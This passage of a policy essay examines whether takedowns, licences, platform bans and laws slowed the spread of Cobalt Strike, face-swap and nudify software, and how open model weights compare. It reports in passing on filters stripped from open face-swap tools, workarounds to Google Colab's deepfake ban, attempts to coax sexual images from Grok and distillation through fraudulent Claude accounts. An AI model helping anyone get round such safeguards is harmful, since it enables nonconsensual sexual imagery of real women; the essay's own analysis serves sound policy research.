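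The figure almost certainly refers to servers that were online, since nobody can count the copies on criminals' own computers. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* reports that it describes copies seen daily. It also fits what Lyons said in August 2024, that the number of active servers had fallen from a thousand a day to "a couple hundred". In the same interview Erdman spoke only of a fall of more than 50%, so the two partners described their results slightly differently.

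A daily count of servers can fall steeply even if criminals set up as many as before. Suppose attackers start 100 servers a week and each stays up for five weeks, so 500 are online on a typical day. If hosts then start removing every server after a week, only 100 are online, an 80% fall. A count of all the servers seen over six months would hardly change. This may partly explain why Spamhaus, which counts servers over six-month periods, reported a rise during the two years in which Fortra reported a steep fall.

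Fortra says its partners now remove servers sooner. On average, they took a server down less than a week after finding it in the United States, and less than two weeks after finding it worldwide. This delays attackers, costs them money and interrupts some intrusions. But in Mandiant's median ransomware case in 2025, nine days passed before the victim discovered the intrusion, so a server outside the United States could easily survive long enough for an attack.

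Some servers may also have escaped the count, because operators can hide a Cobalt Strike server from internet scans by placing another computer in front of it. The *2025 Year in Review* (2026) from Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, lists a widely used tool for doing this. The company found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for over half of the control servers it linked to such attack tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. It attributed the lower share partly to a "slight decline" in Cobalt Strike detections and partly to its own decision to track more tools. Its figures include servers run by legitimate testers.

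Mandiant's records come from actual intrusions, so they do not depend on finding servers from outside. The table sets them beside the main events.

| Year | Share of Mandiant's investigations that found Beacon | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | Cobalt Strike's source code allegedly leaks |
| 2021 | 28% | Microsoft begins its campaign |
| 2022 | 15% | Google publishes rules for detecting hacked copies (November) |
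| 2023 | 10% | US court order (March) |
| 2024 | 5% | Operation Morpheus (June) |
| 2025 | 2% | Fortra reports an 80% fall (March) |

These figures support Fortra's claim that criminals use Cobalt Strike much less than they did, but they give much weaker evidence about why. The share nearly halved in 2022, before the court order. It fell by a third in 2023, the year of the order, and by at least half in each of the next two years, so if the order sped up the decline, the effect took time to appear. Only one earlier year is available for comparison, and use might have levelled off without the takedowns. But attackers had another reason to give up Cobalt Strike, which had become so familiar that Microsoft's Defender antivirus treated every version, licensed or not, as malware.

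### Where the attackers went

Fortra and Microsoft both expected criminals to switch tools, and many alternatives were available. Sliver and Havoc are free, open-source frameworks that do much the same job as Cobalt Strike. Brute Ratel C4 is a commercial, closed-source rival, but Recorded Future notes that cracked copies have circulated on criminal forums, so its maker ran into the same problem as Fortra.

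Spamhaus's reports show these tools becoming more common. Brute Ratel entered its list of the 20 most common malware families in the second half of 2024. In the first half of 2025, Spamhaus recorded big increases for Sliver and Havoc, although it still called Cobalt Strike "ever-present". Cobalt Strike was the most common family until the end of that year, with 20% of the servers linked to the top 20. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) and its full version report that Cobalt Strike fell by 68% in the first half of 2026, while Sliver rose by 58% and took first place.

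Sliver alone cannot have replaced all the lost Cobalt Strike servers. It began the year with fewer servers, so its 58% rise added fewer than Cobalt Strike's 68% fall removed. Spamhaus also found 30% fewer malicious control servers of all kinds. But Cobalt Strike's fall may look larger than it was because its starting count was unusually high. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, short-lived jump in Cobalt Strike servers in December 2025, on networks that had recently changed hands. Six-monthly server counts are too erratic to show precisely how many attackers switched.

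Mandiant's ransomware cases offer more direct evidence of substitution. In 2025 its investigators found the backdoor of AdaptixC2, another free testing framework, in 5% of these cases, as often as they found Qilin ransomware. Ransomware gangs also used ordinary administration programs much more often than malware. Programs such as PsExec, which network managers use to run commands on other machines, arouse less suspicion than Beacon. A gang that loses Cobalt Strike can often carry on with software already on the victim's network.

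The takedowns seem to have had a lasting effect on where and how criminals could run Cobalt Strike. American hosts became a poor choice, and attackers elsewhere lost servers more often. The effect probably depends on Microsoft and Fortra continuing to send notices. When the FBI seized booter websites in a single operation, most of the benefit disappeared within weeks, whereas the campaign against Cobalt Strike has run for years. But neither campaign kept the same capability from anyone willing to learn a different program. Switching was probably hardest for less skilled criminals who had relied on Cobalt Strike's manuals and familiar menus.

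The legal method would also be harder to use against the replacements. Fortra could object to unlicensed copies because it sells licences, but an open-source licence lets anyone copy Sliver. Microsoft could still complain when attackers abuse its code, as it did in the Cobalt Strike case. The hosts could also act under their own rules if someone showed them that a server was being used to attack people rather than to test a client's network.

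### Export licences for intrusion software

Governments have also tried to control exports of attack tools. The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each country then controls under its own laws. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the lists. The controls mainly covered the systems that operate such software or deliver it to a target, and the technology needed to develop it.

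On 20 May 2015, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) published a draft rule to put this into effect. It would have covered equipment and software "specially designed" to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. A Beacon server communicates with a program hidden on somebody else's computer, so the description fitted the ordinary tools of testers as well as those of spies.

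The bureau received hundreds of comments, according to DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule* (2021). Security companies feared that they would need licences for legitimate research and for helping clients under attack. Members of Congress summoned officials to testify and pressed the government to renegotiate the 2013 agreement, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Cybersecurity Community Beware*. The bureau withdrew the draft and negotiated changes to the agreement with the other members.

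The bureau published a new rule in October 2021, postponed it once, and brought it into force on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. An exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. DLA Piper warned that the exception depends so much on the facts of each sale that only a narrow set of exporters could rely on it. The final version, issued later in 2022, tightened an allowance for some government customers and listed seven kinds of buyer that count as governments (Law360, *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*, 2022). The restrictions on government buyers matter most for companies that sell surveillance tools to foreign police and intelligence services.

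Export licensing did little to stop the piracy of Cobalt Strike. The older controls on encryption software already covered the product, and Fortra followed them. Those controls bound the company and its customers, but people who downloaded cracked copies never applied for a licence. The 2021 rule cannot have started the decline in Mandiant's figures by keeping copies from criminals, because every version up to the newest was already circulating without a licence. An export licence also can't do much about a free framework once anyone can download it.

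The controls might work better on mercenary spyware, which private companies sell mostly to governments for secretly monitoring people's phones and computers. There are fewer sellers, and they need contracts, payments and continuing technical support, all of which a government can refuse to license. Even so, Recorded Future reported rising use of mercenary spyware in 2025 and continuing activity by two products, Predator and Candiru's DevilsTongue. The trade has survived the controls, but Recorded Future's comparison with the previous year cannot show whether it would have grown faster without them.

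National differences also weaken the controls. A critic on the blog CyberSecPolitics (2018) argued that the rules could not work as a common system unless one body made all the licensing decisions, and Wassenaar has no such body. In the United States, for example, handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, while some other members have no equivalent rule. A spyware company can avoid stricter rules by selling from a country with looser ones. The United States took a long time to apply the controls, so researchers might be able to measure their effect by comparing companies there with companies in countries that applied them sooner. They would need to know which sales governments refused and what the refused customers bought instead.

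## How did face-swap software spread, and what slowed it?

Fortra could choose who bought Cobalt Strike, but nobody could control who got face-swap software, because an anonymous hobbyist gave away the first widely used version and volunteers have developed it in public ever since. These programs use machine learning, and people call the resulting videos deepfakes, after the hobbyist's user name. Film-makers and satirists use the software, but most of the deepfakes that researchers have counted are sexual videos of women who did not consent to appear in them.

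### From thousands of photographs to one

On 2 November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum for swapping the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report for the detection company Deeptrace. The user's code soon reached GitHub, where other programmers copied and improved it. In January 2018 another Reddit user released FakeApp, a desktop program that let people use the method without writing code. After that, most development took place in two open-source projects, faceswap and DeepFaceLab.

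These early programs had to learn each pair of faces from scratch. The user collected pictures of both people, and the program trained a neural network to reduce a face to a description of its pose and expression, then redraw it as the other person. Training could take days, and the trained network did not work for any other target. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) studied MrDeepFakes, which was the largest open community for sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025. Experienced members told newcomers to collect thousands of pictures of one target, which also needed sorting and cleaning. Some members could not afford a suitable graphics card, and half of the threads in the sections on sexual videos were about solving technical problems.

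A pretrained model removes most of this work. Its developer trains it once on the faces of a great many people, so it learns how faces in general look when they turn or speak. It then needs only enough information to tell one person from another, which a single photograph can supply. Users train nothing themselves, because the developer has already paid for the training, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits from it, as with a language model.

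DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, made a fake nude from one photograph of a clothed woman. By late 2023, several free tools that also needed little data had become available for video. Of the 141 code repositories that MrDeepFakes members had linked to by then, 17 held programs that needed little data.

Open image generators made a similar change possible from 2022. Anyone can adapt a model such as Stable Diffusion to one person's face by training an adapter, a small file that adjusts the published weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found adapters trained on as few as 20 pictures. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that by early 2026 people were using open-weight video models to turn single photographs into short sexual videos. The table lists these methods by the number of pictures they needed.

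| Method | Pictures of the target | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaceLab, as MrDeepFakes members advised | 3,000–15,000 | Sorting pictures, then long training on a powerful graphics card |
| A paid website, 2019 | 250 | Two days' wait |
| An adapter for an open image model, 2024 | About 20 | About 15 minutes of training |
| DeepNude, 2019 | 1 | 30 seconds |
| Open video models, 2026 | 1 | No training, but a powerful graphics card |

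Software that needed only one photograph mattered more than earlier improvements because it changed who could become a target. Thousands of pictures of a film star are online, from every angle, but there may be only a few of a classmate or colleague. The software was also usable by people who could follow simple instructions but would have given up on DeepFaceLab. Shevlane and Dafoe would expect publication to make the most difference to this group.

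The new tools made lower-quality fakes than the old ones. MrDeepFakes members praised them for simple videos but complained about complicated ones, and the market split between cheap, quick fakes and expensive custom work. However, Han and colleagues note that earlier research found that the harm to the person shown does not depend on how realistic the fake is.

### What researchers have counted

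Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, up from 7,964 in December 2018. It classed 96% of them as pornographic, and all the people in the pornographic videos it analysed were women. The four largest deepfake pornography sites had drawn about 134 million views. Deeptrace searched only English-language sources and could not see private messages, so it must have missed some videos. It also sold detection technology, which gave it an interest in showing that the problem was large.

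Han and colleagues collected the public pages of MrDeepFakes in October and November 2023 and found 42,986 sexual videos, with more than 1.5 billion views between them. That was almost three times as many videos as Deeptrace had found four years earlier, though the comparison is rough because the methods differ. Just 657 users had uploaded over 95% of the videos. The site's rules allowed only celebrities as targets, but of the 1,942 people shown most often, 14% fell far below its own thresholds for fame. Sellers advertised custom videos at an average of $87.50, but that average comes from only 58 posts because buyers and sellers usually agreed prices in private.

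"Nudify" services let people make fake nudes without running any software themselves. A customer uploads a photograph to a website or chat program and gets back a fake nude. Earlier research on 20 such websites, summarised by Cui and colleagues, found prices as low as six cents an image. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) identified 54 of these products by name in posts on six Reddit forums between June and November 2025. About two-thirds of the posts that mentioned one included a referral link, which could earn the poster free credits. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* (Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman) found people selling sexually explicit AI images on Fiverr, an ordinary site for hiring freelancers. These studies count advertisements, which show that the services are easy to find but not how many people use them.

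Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted the tools themselves. On Civitai, a website where people share variants of open image models, they found 34,439 variants that their makers had tagged "celebrity". Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found a similar number, with 33,804 of 221,304 items on the site flagged as depicting a real person.

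These figures measure the ability to depict real people, sexually or otherwise. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy", though makers had reason to hide their purpose because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people. A downloaded variant may also be used to make no images or thousands. Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and labelled about one in seven as aimed at an identifiable person. Of those, 96% targeted women.

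The figures also suggest that a better open model adds to misuse even when a substitute exists. Uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when the Flux models came out, even though Stable Diffusion was already available. By December, 44% of the Flux adapters on the site targeted real people. Some of the jump in uploads may have come from people remaking their old variants for the new model.

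Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues collected posts from a 4chan board where users ask strangers to make sexual images, and used automatic classifiers to find 24,105 fakes. They estimated that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. That comparison exaggerates the change, because MrDeepFakes officially allowed only celebrities and the 4chan board has no such rule. The classifier that recognised celebrities was also wrong in 12 of 100 test cases. But the pattern fits the technical explanation. Non-celebrities made up 60% of the targets in videos, which need only one photograph, and 53% in images.

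Open models produced much of this material. A commercial detector attributed more than 40% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL, and about two-thirds of the videos to Wan, a Chinese open-weight model. These attributions are estimates and may be wrong. Hosted models contribute too, since Medeiros and colleagues found forum users discussing ways to get sexual images from Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

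### What developers could prevent

For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 people who worked on or used an open-source deepfake program descended from the Reddit code. The project's leaders publicly opposed sexual deepfakes made without consent, and the researchers examined what the project could do to stop people making them.

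Most of those interviewed thought a licence could do very little. The project used the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run the code for any purpose and requires altered versions to carry the same terms. One contributor said there were "no takesies-backsies". A moderator thought that giving up the open-source licence would "kill the project" because its volunteers would leave. According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Free Software Foundation argues that licences should not forbid even the use of software for torture, partly because nobody could enforce such a term.

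The leaders had also considered a filter to block nude images, but many participants saw no point because anyone could delete it. One feared that users would move to a copy of the program with no rules or moderators. Another thought that a filter would stop a lot of people, since most people who want such videos aren't interested in how the software works.

Han and colleagues' evidence mostly supports the pessimists. One single-photo tool came with a filter. MrDeepFakes members linked to nine altered copies of the tool, and seven of them bypassed the filter. A filter in open software therefore delays unskilled users only until one programmer publishes a copy without it and they hear about it.

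The project tried to limit pornographic deepfakes mainly by refusing to help people make them. Its moderators banned people who asked for advice, and its leaders described this as the best they could do. But MrDeepFakes members said they preferred DeepFaceLab partly because its developer had no objection to sexual use. Four in five questions on the MrDeepFakes help forums got an answer, typically within a few hours. The refusals may have discouraged people who never found those forums, but neither study could count them.

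Outside companies had a clearer influence on the project. Google had removed it from search results, GitHub had put its code behind a login, and Discord had banned some of its members. The leaders adopted a code of conduct, and GitHub then lifted the login requirement. The code of conduct changed how the project presented itself and what its members could discuss, but the program could still do everything it had before. One leader admitted overlooking signs of pornographic use in crash reports because the reports helped him fix the software.

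Several participants argued that their choices hardly mattered because other programs would replace theirs. Some conceded that stopping would delay development, but thought a delay pointless. But the programs were not interchangeable. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFaceLab*, called their program the dominant face-swapping framework, and half the troubleshooting on MrDeepFakes shows how much users depended on expert help. If the maintainers of the leading programs had stopped in 2018, good results might well have stayed difficult to get for longer, though nobody can now measure how much longer.

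A developer can also publish only part of what it has. Several single-photo tools use a pretrained face-swap model from the research project InsightFace, which released a low-resolution version for non-commercial research and kept sharper ones for its own service. The lower quality may have kept amateurs out of the expensive end of the market for a while. A non-commercial licence does little to prevent sexual deepfakes, since many people who make them don't charge. A third of the video requests on MrDeepFakes were unpaid, and the 4chan board is not commercial.

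### Bans on Reddit, Colab and GitHub

Reddit closed the original forum on 7 February 2018, but this barely delayed the people who ran it, as MrDeepFakes opened a week later. By September 2019, Deeptrace had found 20 online communities for making deepfakes. Thirteen of them published membership figures totaling 95,791, counting some people more than once.

Reddit's ban may have delayed wider use of face-swap software. Han and colleagues report that MrDeepFakes had little activity in its first few years and grew quickly from 2021. Reddit would have given the hobby a far larger audience during those early years. But the software was still hard to use, and that alone could explain the slow start. None of these studies compared the growth of deepfakes with what it would have been if Reddit had allowed them.

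In May 2022 Google banned people from training deepfakes on Colab, a service that lets them run programs on Google's graphics processors, partly for free. MrDeepFakes members linked to Colab more than to all the other such services that Han and colleagues counted. Some members soon complained that Colab was cutting them off, but others quickly shared ways around the ban. Two years later, some said Colab still worked for them and others said it did not.

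Han and colleagues conclude from these posts that the ban made deepfakes harder or more expensive to make and may have turned away people with less money or skill, though they call the evidence anecdotal. The ban affected only people without a good graphics card, who had to pay or learn to get around it. Any delay was unlikely to last, because the ban covered training, which single-photo tools soon made unnecessary for simple videos.

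GitHub disabled the main DeepFaceLab repository in August 2024 for breaking its terms. By then, forum members had linked to at least 13 altered copies. Han and colleagues had finished collecting their forum data in November 2023, so they could not test whether the removal slowed anyone.

DeepNude kept spreading after its creators withdrew it. In June 2019 a journalist's critical article brought so many visitors that the app's website crashed within a day. The creators withdrew the app, saying that the world was "not ready for DeepNude". Others soon repackaged it on file-sharing networks, and two new websites advertised improved versions. By the end of July, the creators had sold the software to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

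### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025. A notice on its homepage said that "a critical service provider" had withdrawn permanently and that the site would not relaunch, according to WUSF (2025), a Florida public broadcaster. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. It is not known whether the provider withdrew because of the law.

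Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tried to measure the combined effect of the House vote and the closure on three other websites. They tracked weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. For each website, they estimated what would have happened to the deepfake subforum without the two events, using a weighted mix of other pornographic subforums whose combined posts had risen and fallen like the deepfake subforum's before the vote. To judge whether a gap between the actual and estimated posts could be chance, they repeated the estimate for each of the other subforums and ranked the results. They left two of the websites unnamed to avoid sending them visitors.

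| Website and what they counted | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank of the change among subforums tested |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, posts tagged "fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, posts tagged "celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
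| 4chan request board, posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

A successful deterrent would have caused a lasting fall in activity, and none of the three sites had one. This is good evidence that people who wanted to post or request deepfakes found other places to do so. In a sample of 1,000 threads from the 4chan board, 86% began with a request for a sexual fake of a real person, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals.

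The study is weaker evidence that the vote and the closure caused the increase, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that they did on two of the sites. Posts on Website A began to diverge from the comparison in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. A deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act fell at about that time, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two laws. 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April, so its figures include a recovery from the outage. AI tools were also improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased the number of deepfakes but not posts in other pornographic subforums. Growth caused by better tools would then look like displacement in the comparison.

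The closure removed tens of thousands of videos from one of the 10,000 most popular websites in the world, so fewer people may have come across them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could not tell whether the audience shrank, because they counted posts and contributors, not views. For a woman in one of those videos, the size of the audience may be the more important question.

### Civitai and its payment processors

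Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and lawmakers. Mainstream processors withdrew and it turned to cryptocurrency, while lawmakers were close to finishing the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mention both pressures, but the published studies don't establish which one led to the ban. Newspapers and researchers saw the ban as important, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that called it a "major blow" to the makers of such material.

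Before the ban, hosts' rules had already made some difference. In Hawkins and colleagues' sample, about 4% of the variants on Hugging Face targeted real people, against 18% on Civitai. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, whereas Civitai's rules mainly covered the pictures on display. Part of the gap arose because the researchers counted only adapters on Civitai, and deepfake makers favour adapters. The evidence is better for Civitai's rule against realistic depictions of children. The site blocked attempts to upload models for abusing them, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models that broke the rule.

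Medeiros and colleagues followed a long-running 4chan discussion devoted to sexual fakes, starting in June 2025, after the ban. Mentions of models, adapters and other resources rose briefly in July and August, which they interpret as a sign that sharing had moved there from Civitai, but they had no data from before the ban for comparison. Some users complained that they could no longer find adapters for particular celebrities and had to make new ones privately. The ban delayed these users, at least until someone supplied the file.

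The files mostly survived. Cui and colleagues traced the explicit variants that 4chan users shared in early 2026 and found that nearly all came through one website, which keeps models that other hosts have removed. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still downloadable. A ban by the main host therefore makes variants harder to find but does little to remove those that users have already copied. It can do more to keep new ones from reaching a large audience.

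One small case suggests that taking away rewards also works. In October 2025 the nudify product that Reddit users mentioned most changed its terms so that it could cancel reward schemes and remove credits. Mentions of it fell sharply, and most of the rest were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other products. Payment companies could have a similar effect on services that depend on sales, but not on people who run free models at home.

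### New laws

The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. Its criminal penalties applied at once, but websites had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing images when victims ask. The forum studies all stopped collecting data before that deadline, the latest in March 2026, so at most they can show how people reacted to the threat of prosecution, not whether compulsory removal works.

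Forum users knew about the law and mostly dismissed it. Medeiros and colleagues quote users who noticed that nobody seemed to have been arrested. They also found that experienced members moved the most extreme material to encrypted private groups, which those members thought the law did not reach. The Act punishes people who publish the images and puts duties on websites that host them, but it does not cover people who ask for a fake, write guides or build the tools.

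Britain's Online Safety Act banned sharing sexual deepfakes, and the government has since said it intends to make creating them a crime. The European Union has moved to ban nudify tools under its AI Act, but Medeiros and colleagues report that the ban will not take effect before December 2027. None of these studies has measured the effect of a national ban by comparing countries with and without one.

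There is some sign that laws can influence the most skilled makers. In 2024 a MrDeepFakes staff member told other users that a ban would let him "finally do something else" with his life. When 657 people supplied nearly all of a large website's videos, persuading a few of them to stop could have made a real difference. This kind of enforcement becomes less effective as tools get easier to use, because customers of nudify services don't need skilled makers.

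Skill still matters to some extent. In the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, people made 17,702 requests for images, and the researchers found replies to only 62. Their software missed some replies, so the true number is higher, but many people evidently still wanted fakes they could not make. Among the named users who began posting fakes during the study, 56% had first exchanged messages with someone who taught others. The researchers suggest that the law should also cover people who distribute guides and tools. This might slow the spread of skill, but a badly drafted law could also cover ordinary tutorials for image software.

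### Victims and legitimate users

A woman targeted with face-swap software has no equivalent of the patch a company can install against an exploit. Removing a video deals with one copy, and someone can make another from the same photograph in minutes. Detection does not solve the problem either, because the harm continues when everybody knows the video is fake. Some participants in Widder and colleagues' study argued that spreading deepfakes would teach people to distrust what they see, which might help against political disinformation but would not help a pupil whose classmates are passing round a fake nude. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports of such incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023. Victims may not know about the fakes, since Cui and colleagues found that fakes of ordinary people rarely left the thread where they first appeared.

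Time to prepare therefore helps less here than in software security. Governments could have passed laws and websites could have set up removal procedures before the tools improved, but they mostly did so afterwards. Even with that time, nobody could have made potential victims immune.

Face-swap software also has real benefits. A visual-effects artist helped write the DeepFaceLab paper, which claims results good enough for cinema. Professionals told Widder and colleagues about using face-swapping in marketing and to recreate a dead person at the request of relatives. Others valued it for satire or as a way to learn machine learning. Public counts of deepfakes miss most professional work, since effects shots in films are rarely labeled as deepfakes. One professional guessed that large studios have their own tools that could compete with the free ones, so restrictions would probably hurt independent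 artists and hobbyists more.

Researchers face a similar trade-off. MrDeepFakes members linked to code from 43 academic papers, some of them presented at the leading computer-vision conferences. Han and colleagues ask researchers to think about how they distribute such work and to build in safeguards where they can, but they do not want it suppressed.

Open image models have far more legitimate users than face-swap programs do. About six in seven of the popular variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined did not target an identifiable person. Withdrawing the base models would therefore mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with deepfakes, and it would not remove the copies already in use. Hawkins and colleagues propose a narrower rule that websites host a model of a real person only with evidence of that person's consent. An artist working with a willing actor could usually meet this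 requirement. The rule would do little about tools that work from a single photograph, because they don't need a model of the person.

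## How do model weights differ from the earlier software?

The face-swap tools that need only one photograph run on published model weights, so that precedent is already partly a case of open-weight release. Large language models, which worry governments more, differ from the older software in ways that affect how fast they spread and how much harm a faster spread does. The table compares large language models with the older software on six properties.

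| Property | Encryption software | Exploit frameworks | Face-swap programs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to create an equivalent | Low: one programmer's spare time | Low: a few researchers | Low for the code, higher for a pretrained model | Very high at the frontier, then falling fast |
| Cost to run | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | A graphics card, or a few cents an image from a service | Anything from a laptop to dozens of specialised chips |
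| Skill needed | High for PGP, none in a browser | Moderate | High in 2017, low once one photograph was enough | Low to use, high to set up a large model |
| Can a patch stop the harm? | No | Usually, once people install it | No | For software flaws, but not for fake images or biological weapons |
| Is the main benefit defensive? | Yes, it protects the user | Yes, through testing | No | Only in part |
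| How general is it? | One function | One field | One function | Coding, law, science, images and much else |

### The cost of making an equivalent

Someone who wants a tool that its owner withholds can get a copy or build an equivalent. Copying costs almost nothing in all four cases, but building is cheap in only some of them. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP without funding, between consulting jobs, according to phreak.fm (2026), and an anonymous hobbyist wrote the first popular face-swap program. When an equivalent is that cheap to build, restricting one product does little to stop people who are determined to have such a tool. By 1999, foreign developers were offering 805 encryption products of their own.

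A strong AI model costs far more to develop than the earlier software did. Seger and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023, and developers' budgets have grown enormously since. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals include much more than training one model. But very few organisations can compete at that scale, so independent equivalents should be rarer and appear later than they did for PGP.

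The cost of training also makes publication matter more for model weights than for the earlier software. By Seger and colleagues' lower estimate, Meta spent enough on training Llama 2 to rent the chips to run it for 425,000 hours, or about 48 years, at about $4 an hour. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that training cost, and nobody saved a comparable amount by downloading PGP.

However, catching up costs much less than going first. The price of matching GPT-3 fell about tenfold in a little over two years. A follower can also learn from the leader's answers through distillation. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might send. The gap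 of four to seven months that British officials measured in hacking ability suggests that at least a few developers can afford to follow closely. The high cost of training therefore lengthens the delay, but the length depends on a handful of wealthy followers and whether they publish their weights.

### The cost of running one

PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, as Metasploit still does. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, or specialised AI chips, to run its model of 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Only 16 of the model's 896 sections, called experts, work on any one fragment of text, and the company says a larger group of closely linked chips can share that work more efficiently.

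The model can run on far fewer than 64 chips. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes and an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 12 chips could hold them. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program, uses two H200 servers, which normally contain eight chips each. The model runs more slowly on fewer chips, but an attacker who wants one copy for private use can accept that.

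Nathan Lambert of Interconnects guessed that a model with 8 trillion parameters, the size he thought Claude Mythos might be, would need about 100 H100 chips. The guess looks reasonable. Stored as compactly as Kimi K3, such a model would fill about 4.5 terabytes, which 56 H100s could hold, leaving the rest for speed. His price of $10,000 a day comes to $100 per chip. At that rate, Kimi K3 would cost about $1,600 a day on 16 chips and $6,400 on 64, or somewhat more in practice because H200s are newer. A ransomware gang could pay for a week of that but most individuals could not, so Lambert wrote that releasing such a model "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager".

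Most people who want a large open-weight model will rent access to it. Moonshot charges $3 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Kimi K3 reads and $15 for every million it writes, so a job that reads ten million tokens and writes one million costs at most $45. Because Moonshot hosts the model for these customers, it can monitor their use.

Running costs are also falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question, using OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Across the tests, the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. If the cost of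 Mythos's abilities followed that trend, work that cost $10,000 a day would cost about $770 a day after one year and $59 after two.

The saving in the science example came from a newer model that matched the old one, so it does not mean that a downloaded file gets 13 times cheaper to run each year. To get a similar saving, someone holding the weights of Kimi K3 has to wait for a developer to publish a smaller model that is just as good. Both models in the example are hosted, so the price fell first for customers whom OpenAI can monitor.

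The wait before frontier capabilities reach consumer hardware may be short. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. Commey notes that DeepSeek released six smaller distilled versions along with its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss the same year in two sizes, one for a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and one that needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

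It is uncertain how far these figures apply to misuse. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. An intrusion that lasts for days is also much harder for a model than an exam question, so the price of a working attack may fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold depending on the test and the level of performance.

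Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls by about 66% a quarter just after that level first appears, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Running costs should therefore make the largest models spread more slowly than PGP could have, but most of that barrier would disappear within a year or two.

### Skill and patches

Each of the older tools became widely used only after someone made it easy to use. Browser makers built in encryption, and pretrained models made face-swapping possible without days of training. People can give a language model requests in plain English from the start. Setting up a large model takes engineers, and Lambert points out that a leading system also depends on the software around the weights, which lets a model run commands and use other programs. But one capable person can package all this for everyone else, as FakeApp's developer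 did for face-swapping.

A model can also supply skill that its user lacks. Metasploit's users have to work out which exploit suits which machine and why an exploit failed, whereas a capable model can do much of that for them. The group that Shevlane and Dafoe argue publication helps most therefore grows to include people who could not have followed the instructions for Metasploit. In this respect, weights are much more like the single-photograph face-swap tools than PGP, which strengthens the case for caution.

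Whether people can repair the harm depends on how the model is used. A software company can patch a flaw that a model finds, but it must check the patch and get customers to install it. Commey notes that attackers have several steps to complete too, since they must choose a target, get in, stay in and avoid discovery. But he adds that producing possible attacks often takes fewer resources than checking every patch.

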